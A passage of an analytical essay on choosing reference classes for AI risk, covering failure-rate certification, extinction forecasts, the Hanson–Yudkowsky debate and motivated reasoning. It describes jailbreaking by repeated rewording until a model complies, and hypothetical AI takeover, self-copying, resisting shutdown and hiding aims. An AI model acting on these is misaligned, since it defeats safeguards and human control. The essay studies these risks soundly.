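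The fitted curve is meant to save work on each picture, but it has to be accurate far beyond the data. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average. If the tester underestimated the standard deviation by a tenth, the true risk would be roughly 25 to 35 times the certified one. In the checks that Levy and Perl cite, the method came within 0.17 percentage points of the right answer for language models given text with typing errors. That error is small compared with a failure rate of 5 percent, but it is 1.7 million times the proposed limit. The scores from such text also often don't follow a normal curve, and when they don't, the method's formal guarantee no longer holds.

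The proposal also mixes units, because its limit is per hour of operation while the test measures failures per altered picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If failures were independent across pictures, the limit per picture would be about one in 100 trillion. Consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so the right limit is probably less strict, but the authority would have to settle the conversion for the certificate to be meaningful.

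With a looser limit of one failure in 1,000, the same formula requires about 2.3 million pictures, which a developer could manage. That limit might suit a system whose errors do little harm and are easy to correct.

The main obstacle to applying Levy and Perl's method to dangerous capabilities is that they deliberately leave out attackers. Their method treats failures as random, like glare on a lens, but someone who wants forbidden help will keep rewording the request until one version works. They cite research in which small wording changes switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. If one rewording in 20 got through and attempts were independent, a person who tried 59 versions would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

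## Does AI catastrophe have a reference class at all?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the probability of one by counting cases, the way evaluators can try 59 versions of a forbidden request and count how many succeed. Many people estimate it anyway, and their estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. Most are estimates of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The danger they consider usually comes from a hypothetical superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people at almost everything.

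### No past cases, no theory, no track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on any estimate of the probability of AI extinction. A forecaster can defend a probability by citing similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for AI extinction.

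They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, and that human extinction from AI differs from other events only in degree. An insurer who switches to another set of past accidents might change a driver's estimated risk by 20 percent, which is tolerable. Political events are harder to classify. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, forecasters could have classed its exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Human extinction from AI is much less like anything on record. We can't learn from animal extinctions or industrial accidents whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

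A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has ever destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some forecasters have assumed that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control such a system.

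That leaves the forecaster's own record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability. One reports it, but the other never gives a figure below 1 percent and so badly overstates the risk of one-in-a-million events. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better.

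This number depends heavily on the set-up. Their forecasters answer different questions, about events of every probability, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference on rare ones. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with less than a 1 percent chance, about 1,000 would be enough. A research institute could ask that many questions about dam failures and rare diseases. But success at forecasting dam failures is only relevant if the skill carries over to forecasting AI extinction, and we can't check that without similar cases. So the objection about track records is sound mainly because we lack similar cases, which is the objection about reference classes.

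Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it. That worry is reasonable. They also worry that the way forecasts are scored pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, and someone who thinks the true risk could equally well be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 percent does best by reporting the average, 3.4 percent, rather than the middle value, 0.1 percent. This worry is weaker, because the average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths.

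### Deciding without a probability

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety measure costs $20 billion and would reduce the chance of human extinction by a hundredth of its current level. If the government counts only the 8 billion people alive today and values each life at $1 million, the measure is worth its cost when

p × 0.01 × 8 billion × $1 million > $20 billion

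where p is the chance of extinction. This holds when p is above 0.025 percent. A government that rejects the measure is acting as if the chance were lower, or as if the measure wouldn't work.

A very rough estimate is enough for this decision. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3 percent and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Both figures are well above the 0.025 percent threshold. If the measure cost $2 trillion, the threshold would be 2.5 percent and the two estimates would lead to different decisions. Uncertainty about the risk therefore matters more for expensive policies.

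Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the reduction of one hundredth is also a guess. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. That argument would apply even to a well-informed guess.

But they then write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting below the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it. The reader adds that a cautious government would also want policies that work well if the risk is high.

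Another reader asks what precautions we should assume when estimating the probability. If we would deflect any asteroid we saw coming, the chance of dying from one is close to zero, but that would be a bad reason to stop watching for asteroids. The useful figure is the risk without precautions. For AI, that risk is hard to define because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

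### Inventions, extinct animals and conquered peoples

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used imperfect reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, and the share of humanity's available resources that it would come to control. He called the work rough and invited readers to change his weights.

Past inventions are the most obvious class. None has wiped out humanity, but a probability of zero would be too confident. He used a standard correction, which gives the next invention, after n harmless ones, a chance of

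0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

He searched a list of historic inventions for those that might have seemed to threaten extinction. Grouping them into 10 categories gives an estimated 4.5 percent chance of extinction within ten years of the next such invention. Counting them individually gives about 90 inventions and lowers the estimate to 0.5 percent, although the history is the same. The class also can't include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to count it.

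Failed predictions of doom form a larger class. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* argues that people have predicted harm from hundreds or thousands of technologies, and that nearly all of these predictions were exaggerated or false. With 1,000 failures, the same formula gives the next prediction a 0.05 percent chance of coming true. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast based only on alarm. But some warnings, such as those about asbestos, were correct, and the predictions in this class have little in common beyond expressing worry.

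A more frightening comparison is with animals that met a more capable species. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out after humans arrived. If superhuman AI would affect us as we affected them, the prior for extinction might be 50 percent. But Freitas-Groff points out that humans may be an unusual example of an intelligent species. As far as he knows, the other seven species of great ape have caused no extinctions, so the average across all eight is 6.25 percent. Averaged across 450 primate species, it is 0.11 percent.

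Dividing by eight treats superhuman AI as a great ape species picked at random. Gorillas are cleverer than the animals around them and haven't wiped them out, so greater intelligence alone is not enough to destroy other species. But people who fear AI expect it to do science and run industries, which only humans have done, so they would compare it with humans alone and not divide by eight. We also differ from victims such as mammoths, which bred slowly and had no part in designing humans. We are numerous, live on every continent and will build the AI ourselves.

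In a conquest, both sides belong to the same species. European states took control of most of the Americas with the help of better weapons, local allies and disease, which suggests that a newcomer can take power without killing everyone. Freitas-Groff considered using the decline of indigenous peoples, including a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will disappear, but decided that much of it reflected assimilation, which is not much like extinction. Conquest is a better guide to loss of control than to extinction, though we remember successful conquests more readily than failed ones. The conquerors also arrived with aims of their own, and whether an AI system would have such aims is one of the main points in dispute.

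Deadly accidents would be a natural class if AI had caused more of them. Suppose we record every AI accident that kills at least 10 people, and the chance that one of them kills more than x people is (10/x)^α, a heavy-tailed distribution. If α is 1, about one accident in 800 million would kill all 8 billion of us, but if α is 0.5, about one in 28,000 would. We couldn't reliably tell these values apart from ten accidents. Freitas-Groff tried a similar extrapolation from a database of AI incidents, of which probably fewer than ten had killed anyone, and he warned readers not to trust it. The method also assumes that a catastrophe would be a bigger version of an ordinary accident, which would be wrong if an AI system were deliberately working against people.

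### Averaging classes that disagree

The table gives his weighted average for each class over the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | – |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
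| Known threats, such as asteroids and pandemics | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |

Freitas-Groff concluded that reasonable priors for AI control over human resources run from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. Those for extinction run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03 to 4 percent.

For governments and companies, the prior for control reflects things like their share of the world's assets and employment, so a prior of 20 percent does not mean a 20 percent chance that AI seizes power. Much of this control is harmless or useful, and people could gladly hand over a fifth of the economy to automated factories. Still, the gap between the two sets of priors shows that in most of these classes, powerful newcomers take resources far more often than they exterminate anyone.

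The average for extinction depends on the weights and on the type of average. Using his figures for three of the classes, we can calculate:

| Weights on species, known threats and inventions | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Equal | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 1.1% | 0.02% |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 250, even though they use the same evidence. A geometric mean multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, so a single tiny estimate pulls it down sharply. Using it makes sense if every class is a noisy measurement of the same risk. If we think one class is right but don't know which, the arithmetic mean is more appropriate, and the result then depends mostly on how much weight we give the most alarming class. The second case seems closer to the truth here. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class,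 so readers who find that comparison far-fetched should end up with a much lower figure than his 4 percent.

He thinks the exercise is useful even if people keep proposing rival classes, because it shows which ones someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. The estimate can also serve as a starting point for other arguments. Suppose we find evidence that is ten times more likely if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. That would raise a prior of 4 percent to 29 percent, but a prior of 0.03 percent to only 0.3 percent.

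These classes do not strictly bound the risk, since another class could fall outside their range. But they give little support to the belief that extinction is almost certain, or that its chance is one in a billion. Someone who holds either belief needs a strong argument from the details of AI itself.

### The 2022 tournament and later panels

The 2022 tournament was the most elaborate attempt to have people weigh such considerations together. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and gave them incentives both to be accurate and to persuade each other. They argued for months, but few changed their minds. Forecasts varied widely around the medians of 3 and 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter gave 12 percent or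 more.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT launched. Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) examined 38 of them. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

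The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like climate technology, and accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. We therefore can't conclude that the experts' 3 percent was also closer to the truth. The superforecasters' errors do weaken any low estimate that relied on slow progress in AI, but not one that relied on people's ability to control it.

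More recent panels ask about different outcomes, so their figures are not a trend.

| Panel | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
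| LEAP, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| LEAP, mid-2026 | AI event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the Delphi study, in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revised their answers. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. On average, they gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical, cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, but all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

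The definition of "catastrophic" is broad here. A million deaths met it, but so did a loss of $100 billion, which is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths at $10 million a life, a value in the range that American regulators use. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave more extreme disasters, such as 800 million deaths, only a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance by 2030. We also can't calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe by treating the 18 risks as independent, because many would happen together or not at all. If each had a 10 percent chance, that method would give 85 percent. The experts did not estimate the combined chance.

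*Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The figures in the table are experts' medians from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Asking separately about slow and rapid progress improves on the tournament because it separates disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about how dangerous capable AI would be. Experts consider the catastrophe five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70 percent probability, slightly higher than the experts did.

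None of these panels supplies the missing base rate. If the participants share a mistaken assumption, averaging their answers will not correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that later forecasters will anchor on published medians, which could narrow the range of estimates even if no one has learned anything new.

### Hanson's outside view and Yudkowsky's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks history contains a suitable reference class, and that it is mostly reassuring. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he describes the past as a series of abrupt jumps in the rate of economic growth. By his figures, the largest animal brains took 34 million years to double in size. The human population then doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each transition made growth between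 57 and 267 times faster. Another jump of that size would have the economy doubling every three weeks to three months, and Hanson thinks AI would be the most likely cause.

This class gives reason to expect enormous change but not extinction. Hanson (2023) observes in *AI risk, again* that large parts of the world grew together in earlier transitions, and that no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. For the problem of control, he uses organisations as the class. He argues that companies and governments are in effect superintelligent compared with one person, and that their leaders take advantage of their positions, but competition keeps the harm tolerable. Hanson (2017) concludes in *An Outside View of AI Control* that failures would mostly hurt the people closest to them, such as investors in a firm that let AI make its decisions.

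The transitions look less reassuring for those who lost out. Farmers displaced hunters across most of the world, and many other species were harmed by the rise of humans. Hanson himself warns that people who don't speed up with the rest of the economy face greater risks unless they have allies who do. Organisations are also limited by the people in them, who need food, get tired and can refuse to obey, while an AI system might have none of these limits.

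The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to judging self-improving AI by reference classes at all. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) accepts that the outside view, which predicts a case from similar past cases, works for homework. In one experiment, students expected to finish essays 10 days before the deadline and finished 1 day before, just as they had said they usually did. Yudkowsky argues that the method works there because each new essay is much like the earlier ones, whereas the arrival of self-improving AI is much less like the invention of farming. He could equally well class such AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that people who expect continuity will look foolish. He would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

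Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how to argue. Hanson had written that people dwell on the details of a case to show off their knowledge, and Yudkowsky took this as an attempt to end the argument. Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on the details. He described outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use longer chains of reasoning about less familiar concepts, such as "self-improvement". Hanson said we should check the track record of those concepts too.

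Yudkowsky sensibly proposes listing the past events without their labels and asking how much we can learn from them about the new one. By that test, three earlier jumps in growth are weak evidence about whether AI will obey us. But Yudkowsky's own method has no record of success on this question either. Later events have counted against both men's predictions. Hanson wrote in 2017 that, without computer emulations of human brains, AI able to do almost all jobs was several centuries away, an estimate that now looks much too long. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself and pull far ahead, but so far several rival companies have advanced together.

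### Normal technology, or a different kind of thing

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet. They mean this as a description of current AI, a forecast and a recommendation. New methods can appear quickly, but people take much longer to turn them into products and reorganise their work around them, so the largest economic effects should take decades. On this view, people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

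This is in some tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay. They reject numerical forecasts of extinction because no past case is close enough, yet they draw on past technologies to argue that AI will remain controllable. The two positions are compatible if past technologies are similar enough to AI to suggest a likely outcome, but not similar enough to supply a probability. They do say that they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify it. But the dispute over extinction is about unlikely outcomes, and we can infer little about those from the median. Someone could agree that AI will most likely resemble electricity and still think there is a 5 percent chance that it won't.

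People who worry about catastrophe have a similar problem. Whenever a base rate counts against catastrophe, they can answer that AI is different. They can say that companies have stayed under control only because they aren't as smart as a superintelligence would be, or that superintelligence would remove the obstacles that slow the spread of new technologies. Because nobody has seen such a system, they can give it whatever properties would support their argument. No observation could count against the claim that AI is different when it is used this way.

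The reply is better with a specific difference and an explanation of how it would change the outcome. Electricity can't make plans or copy itself to another computer, and a system that did both could resist being switched off. That is a good reason to doubt electricity as a guide to whether people can keep control, but a much weaker reason to doubt it as a guide to how fast hospitals will adopt new tools, since hospitals would still have to retrain staff and satisfy regulators.

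Naming the difference also lets us look for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods to improve faster than people adopt them, so high scores on mathematics tests don't settle the matter. Their view would be hard to defend if AI took over large parts of the economy within a few years, or if ordinary safeguards repeatedly failed to keep capable systems under control. People who expect AI to escape control would have reason to think it less likely if increasingly capable systems planned and acted for long periods without resisting correction, though a system that hid its aims would behave the same way for a while.

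## How do people choose reference classes to suit a conclusion?

Motivated selection means choosing a reference class because of the conclusion it yields, whether knowingly or not. Freitas-Groff's figures for extinction give answers that differ by a factor of more than 250, depending on how someone weights and averages three classes. People who already fear AI, or already find the fear absurd, can therefore easily choose a respectable class that supports their view.

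Lawyers knowingly choose reference classes that help their clients. In Cheng's example of the chemical spill, each side is supposed to do this, and the jury knows it and hears each side object to the other's choice. The same behaviour does more damage in a press release or a company's safety report, where nobody speaks for the other side and readers may mistake the advocate for a neutral expert.

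Someone with an unnoticed bias would sincerely deny having chosen the class for its result. Other cases fall between unnoticed bias and deliberate choice. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) reported that people recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning. For example, a campaigner who believes that chatbots endanger children might partly realize that a comparison is stretched but use it anyway because they think the cause is good.

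### Stopping when the answer is welcome

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people can't believe whatever they like. Someone who wants a particular conclusion still tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and gives up the conclusion if they can't. But their search of memory is biased towards facts and rules that support the conclusion, and they don't realise that with a different goal they would have remembered others and perhaps justified the opposite view. Psychologists call this an "illusion of objectivity".

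The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that a preference also affects when people stop looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a description of their experiments. In one, participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result. In another experiment, participants read damning information about a student one piece at a time and kept reading longer if they liked the student.

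Stopping the search at the first reference class that gives the hoped-for answer can bias the choice even when every available class is sound. Suppose an analyst could compare a new AI system with any of three equally defensible classes, and each has an independent, even chance of making the system look safe. An analyst who checks one class at random will report that the system looks safe half the time. An analyst who hopes it is safe, and keeps looking until she finds a reassuring class or runs out of classes, will report that it looks safe 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). An analyst who hopes to find danger and searches the same way will report danger just as often.

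People also examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Participants found more fault with whichever study contradicted their view, citing problems such as small samples or missing controls, and the two sides' views moved further apart. Kunda points out that the researchers had supplied a list of criticisms, and that a single study swayed both sides before they saw it. She adds that people may find a contrary study less plausible because of what they already believe, even if they have no wish to reach a particular conclusion.

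One of Kunda's experiments partly rules out that second explanation. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

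Selective scrutiny can mislead even if every criticism is correct. Suppose a company's estimate of the harm from its chatbot contains six errors, three that each raise it by 10 deaths and three that each lower it by 10. The errors cancel out, so the estimate is right by luck. If the company looks for and fixes only the three errors that make its product look worse, each correction will be valid, but the new estimate will be 30 deaths too low.

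### Experiments in which people chose the comparison

Kunda describes an experiment on base rates by Ginossar and Trope. A witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and participants estimate the chance that this is true. If 15 percent of the city's cabs are green and the witness is right 80 percent of the time, the answer is 41 percent:

(0.15 × 0.8) ÷ (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

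When people estimate the chance that a cab in an accident was green, they usually ignore the base rate (the share of cabs that are green) and rely on the witness. But when Ginossar and Trope asked participants to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, the participants used the base rate and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. Kunda notes that they might simply have thought harder. The experiment couldn't show whether they would have ignored a base rate that hurt their client.

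Van Boven, Ramos and colleagues tested this more directly in *It depends*. They told 307 Israeli students about a plan to reduce crime by expelling Eritrean and Sudanese asylum seekers from South Tel Aviv. Everyone saw the same statistics, including the share of criminals who were asylum seekers (the "hit rate") and the share of asylum seekers who were criminals. Each student then chose the figure they considered most important. Supporters of the plan tended to choose the hit rate, while opponents tended to choose the other figure, which was far less alarming.

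The pattern also held among Americans for a ban on Muslim travel, which Republicans tend to favour, and a ban on assault weapons, which Democrats tend to favour. Asking people which figure an unbiased expert would choose reduced the gap but didn't close it. Skill with numbers didn't reduce it. In the American study the gap was wider among more numerate people, though not in the Israeli one.

Van Boven and colleagues consider the hit rate the wrong figure for judging such policies, but supporters and opponents of a ban both need two figures. Suppose criminals commit 100 large frauds a year with cloned voices, and 60 of them use a free AI model that 3 million people have downloaded. The hit rate is 60 percent, but only one download in 50,000 leads to a fraud. A ban that worked perfectly would prevent 60 percent of the frauds and take the model away from about 50,000 people for each fraud prevented.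 Someone who quotes only the hit rate is hiding how many people would lose the model, and someone who quotes only the rate per download is hiding how much fraud the ban would prevent.

Audia, Brion and Greve (2015), in *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations*, studied a choice closer to the one AI developers face. Participants played the chief executive of a waste company and picked other companies to compare it with. Most picked similar companies that were doing better, as someone who wanted an accurate answer would. When their own company was doing badly, more of them picked weaker and less similar companies, and those who did so saw less need to change. According to IESE Insight's *To promote change, take off the rose-colored glasses*, the participants who chose flattering comparisons were still a minority, and they had no audience to impress. So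 people don't usually choose biased comparisons, but they are more likely to when an honest one would be unflattering.

Picking one class and discarding the rest makes a small bias more harmful. Suppose one class implies a risk of 0.1 percent and another implies 10 percent, and a slight preference raises someone's confidence in the second class from 49 to 51 percent. If she averages the two, weighted by her confidence in each, her estimate rises from 4.95 to 5.15 percent. But if she adopts whichever class seems better, it jumps from 0.1 to 10 percent. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) reports an experiment with two competing models of the evidence, and suggests that people may reach the belief they prefer while following the explanation that seems best to them. The experiment recorded only people's beliefs, so it couldn't measure how often they switched models.

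### Twenty-nine teams, one dataset

Bias is hard to spot from outside because honest analysts also disagree. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same records of football players and referees. They asked each team whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

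The teams' estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from 11 percent lower to almost three times as high, with a median of 31 percent higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. Much of the disagreement came from decisions that resemble the choice of a reference class, such as whether to compare a defender with all players or only with other defenders. The teams combined such decisions in 21 different ways. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise explained their results.

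Someone with a stake in the answer could exploit this without doing anything improper. They could run several of the 29 analyses and publish only the one they liked, and readers would see a competent piece of work. Five yes-or-no decisions produce 32 versions of an analysis. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance of showing a spurious effect, there would be an 81 percent chance that at least one did. The real figure would be lower because the versions share data.

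How much people can reasonably disagree about the reference class also depends on the subject. Changing the human benchmark lowers Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco from 90 to 73 percent, a meaningful difference, but Waymo still looks safer than human drivers. For chatbots and suicide, or for extinction, the choice of class can reverse the conclusion.

### Five common moves

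Both alarmed and dismissive speakers make the moves below. The examples show how each move works, and don't prove that the speaker was biased.

A speaker can switch between totals and rates to suit a conclusion. When Altman answered Musk, he gave a denominator for the ChatGPT deaths but only a total for the Autopilot deaths, and both choices helped his case.

Widening a class can make a harm look larger or smaller. Harrison Dupré's tally of nine deaths includes a woman whose son killed her, as well as users who died by suicide. The LessWrong commenter who compared AI fears with hundreds or thousands of exaggerated predictions made the harm look smaller, because a few correct warnings hardly counted in so wide a class. Narrowing a class can also suit a conclusion, but NHTSA did it properly when it removed 15 of the 29 fatal Autopilot crashes and gave a reason for removing each one.

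The choice of time window can matter as much. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) writes that fears about AI safety have taken over public discussion at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. The alarm of September 2026 looks routine as the latest in that series, but it arose partly because the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three years without a catastrophe are little evidence against a warning about 2030. Yudkowsky pointed out that he could start the window at the origin of life instead, and a window that long contains a few events that changed everything.

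Defenders of a product often compare it with the worst alternative. ITIF compares chatbots with the shortage of mental health professionals. That comparison is fair for someone who would otherwise have no help at night, but not for someone who would have called a counsellor. Critics can instead choose a frightening precedent, as Bernstein did when she compared a lack of social connection to smoking.

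Finally, a speaker can declare the case unique. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in unfamiliar ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject every reference class offered for human extinction from AI because none is similar enough. Either objection may be correct. It is suspicious when someone raises it only against comparisons they dislike, for example by refusing all human benchmarks for AI and then citing the history of asbestos.

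### Reference class tennis

Suppose one person says that AI is like earlier inventions, none of which wiped us out. Her opponent says it is more like the arrival of humans among the mammoths. She replies that it is like the many technologies that people wrongly feared, and he replies that those technologies couldn't plan. Each reply names another reference class, and nobody has a rule for deciding which one is right. This is called "reference class tennis", a name that the LessWrong entry *inside outside view* traces to Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson.

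*The Outside View isn't magic*, a 2017 LessWrong post, argues that people no longer need to dispute the reference class once they have a good causal explanation. Its example is a minister who rewards schools for better test scores. We know the scheme will fail because schools can raise scores without teaching children more, so we don't need to argue about which earlier policies belong in the class. The post also criticises Hanson's series of growth jumps for having few data points, which someone had to select, and for grouping events that already have separate explanations. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that the way innovations spread might be a common cause of the jumps.

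This advice works well for driverless cars. We know that people crash more at 2 a.m. partly because some of them are drunk, so an argument about which drivers to compare becomes an argument about things we can measure. The advice is less helpful for superintelligence, where people disagree about the causal explanation. The label can also be unfair, because it implies that the other person is choosing classes to win. Someone can use it to dismiss a careful comparison without examining the comparison.

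### A manual for chemical plants

Public relations staff worked on these problems long before chatbots existed. Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988), in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, advised the managers of American chemical plants on how to explain risks to their neighbours. The manual's publisher, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, was not neutral. Sandman later recalled that the association had most wanted the appendices, which held tables of risk statistics, and that the three of them wrote the rest of the manual to soften those tables.

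The chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* ranks comparisons by how well its authors expected the public to receive them. The last column of the table below applies each rank to AI.

| Rank | Kind of comparison | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at two times, or against an official standard | A robotaxi fleet's crash rate this year and last year |
| 2 | Doing something and not doing it | Injuries in a city with and without robotaxis |
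| 3 | One source of a harm and all its sources | Suicides linked to chatbots and all suicides |
| 4 | Risk and benefit, or other specific causes of the same harm | Crashes caused by software and by alcohol |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks | Deaths linked to chatbots and deaths on the road |

The authors' classic example of the lowest-ranked kind of comparison is a manager who tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than the drive to the meeting. The audience will take this to mean that anyone who drives has given up the right to object to the plant, which the authors call a false argument. They advise managers to admit the company's stake and to point people towards sources with other biases.

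The manual's ranking was based on experience rather than a test. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four diverse groups to judge 14 statements from the manual. The statements concerned an imaginary plant whose emissions cause 0.007 extra cancers a year, or about one every 143 years, in a town of 3,500 people. The groups' judgments did not correlate with the manual's ranking.

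Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) admitted in their reply, *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, that they were surprised people had rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly well. They suggested that the setting was too calm, and that the comparison had done well because it claimed only to give a sense of scale. Johnson (2003) tested the first suggestion in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* by adding a scenario with an angry town to a study of more than 200 New Jersey residents. The ranking of comparisons still failed, and individuals differed so much that no single order would have suited them all.

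Slovic and his colleagues also ran a mock trial with 117 people as jurors. A company had supplied asbestos insulation for a school, and three years there raised a pupil's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million. Of the jurors who saw only that figure, 54 percent found the company guilty of exposing people to unreasonable risk. A second group also saw reassuring testimony from a defence expert and a table listing the risk from eating peanut butter every day as 11 in a million. Only 30 percent of that group found the company guilty. A third group also read testimony from an opposing expert, who objected that the pupils hadn't chosen the risk and that accepting one risk doesn't make a smaller one acceptable, and 52 percent of them found the company guilty.

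The first two groups had only 30 and 27 members, so the true effect of the table and testimony could be anywhere from about zero to almost 50 percentage points. Johnson repeated the trial in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (2002) and found the same effects, but much weaker. People's general beliefs about risk mattered more than either expert. When the defence expert dismissed the likely criticisms in advance, the later critique had less influence. A skilled advocate can therefore protect a comparison from criticism, even when the criticism is right.

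### How to recognise a motivated choice

We can test a choice of reference class by asking whether the speaker would keep it if it gave the opposite result. Kunda recommends that experimenters use a similar test to show that a goal biases people's choice of rule, by checking whether people drop the rule when it works against them. We can't observe what a speaker would have done, but written policies sometimes reveal it. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. If rivals are the right comparison, a rival with stronger safeguards should also be a reason for OpenAI to tighten its own. Anthropic's policy includes such a commitment for some circumstances. Researchers who publish a benchmark before the results, as Waymo's did for fatal crashes, come closest to passing this test.

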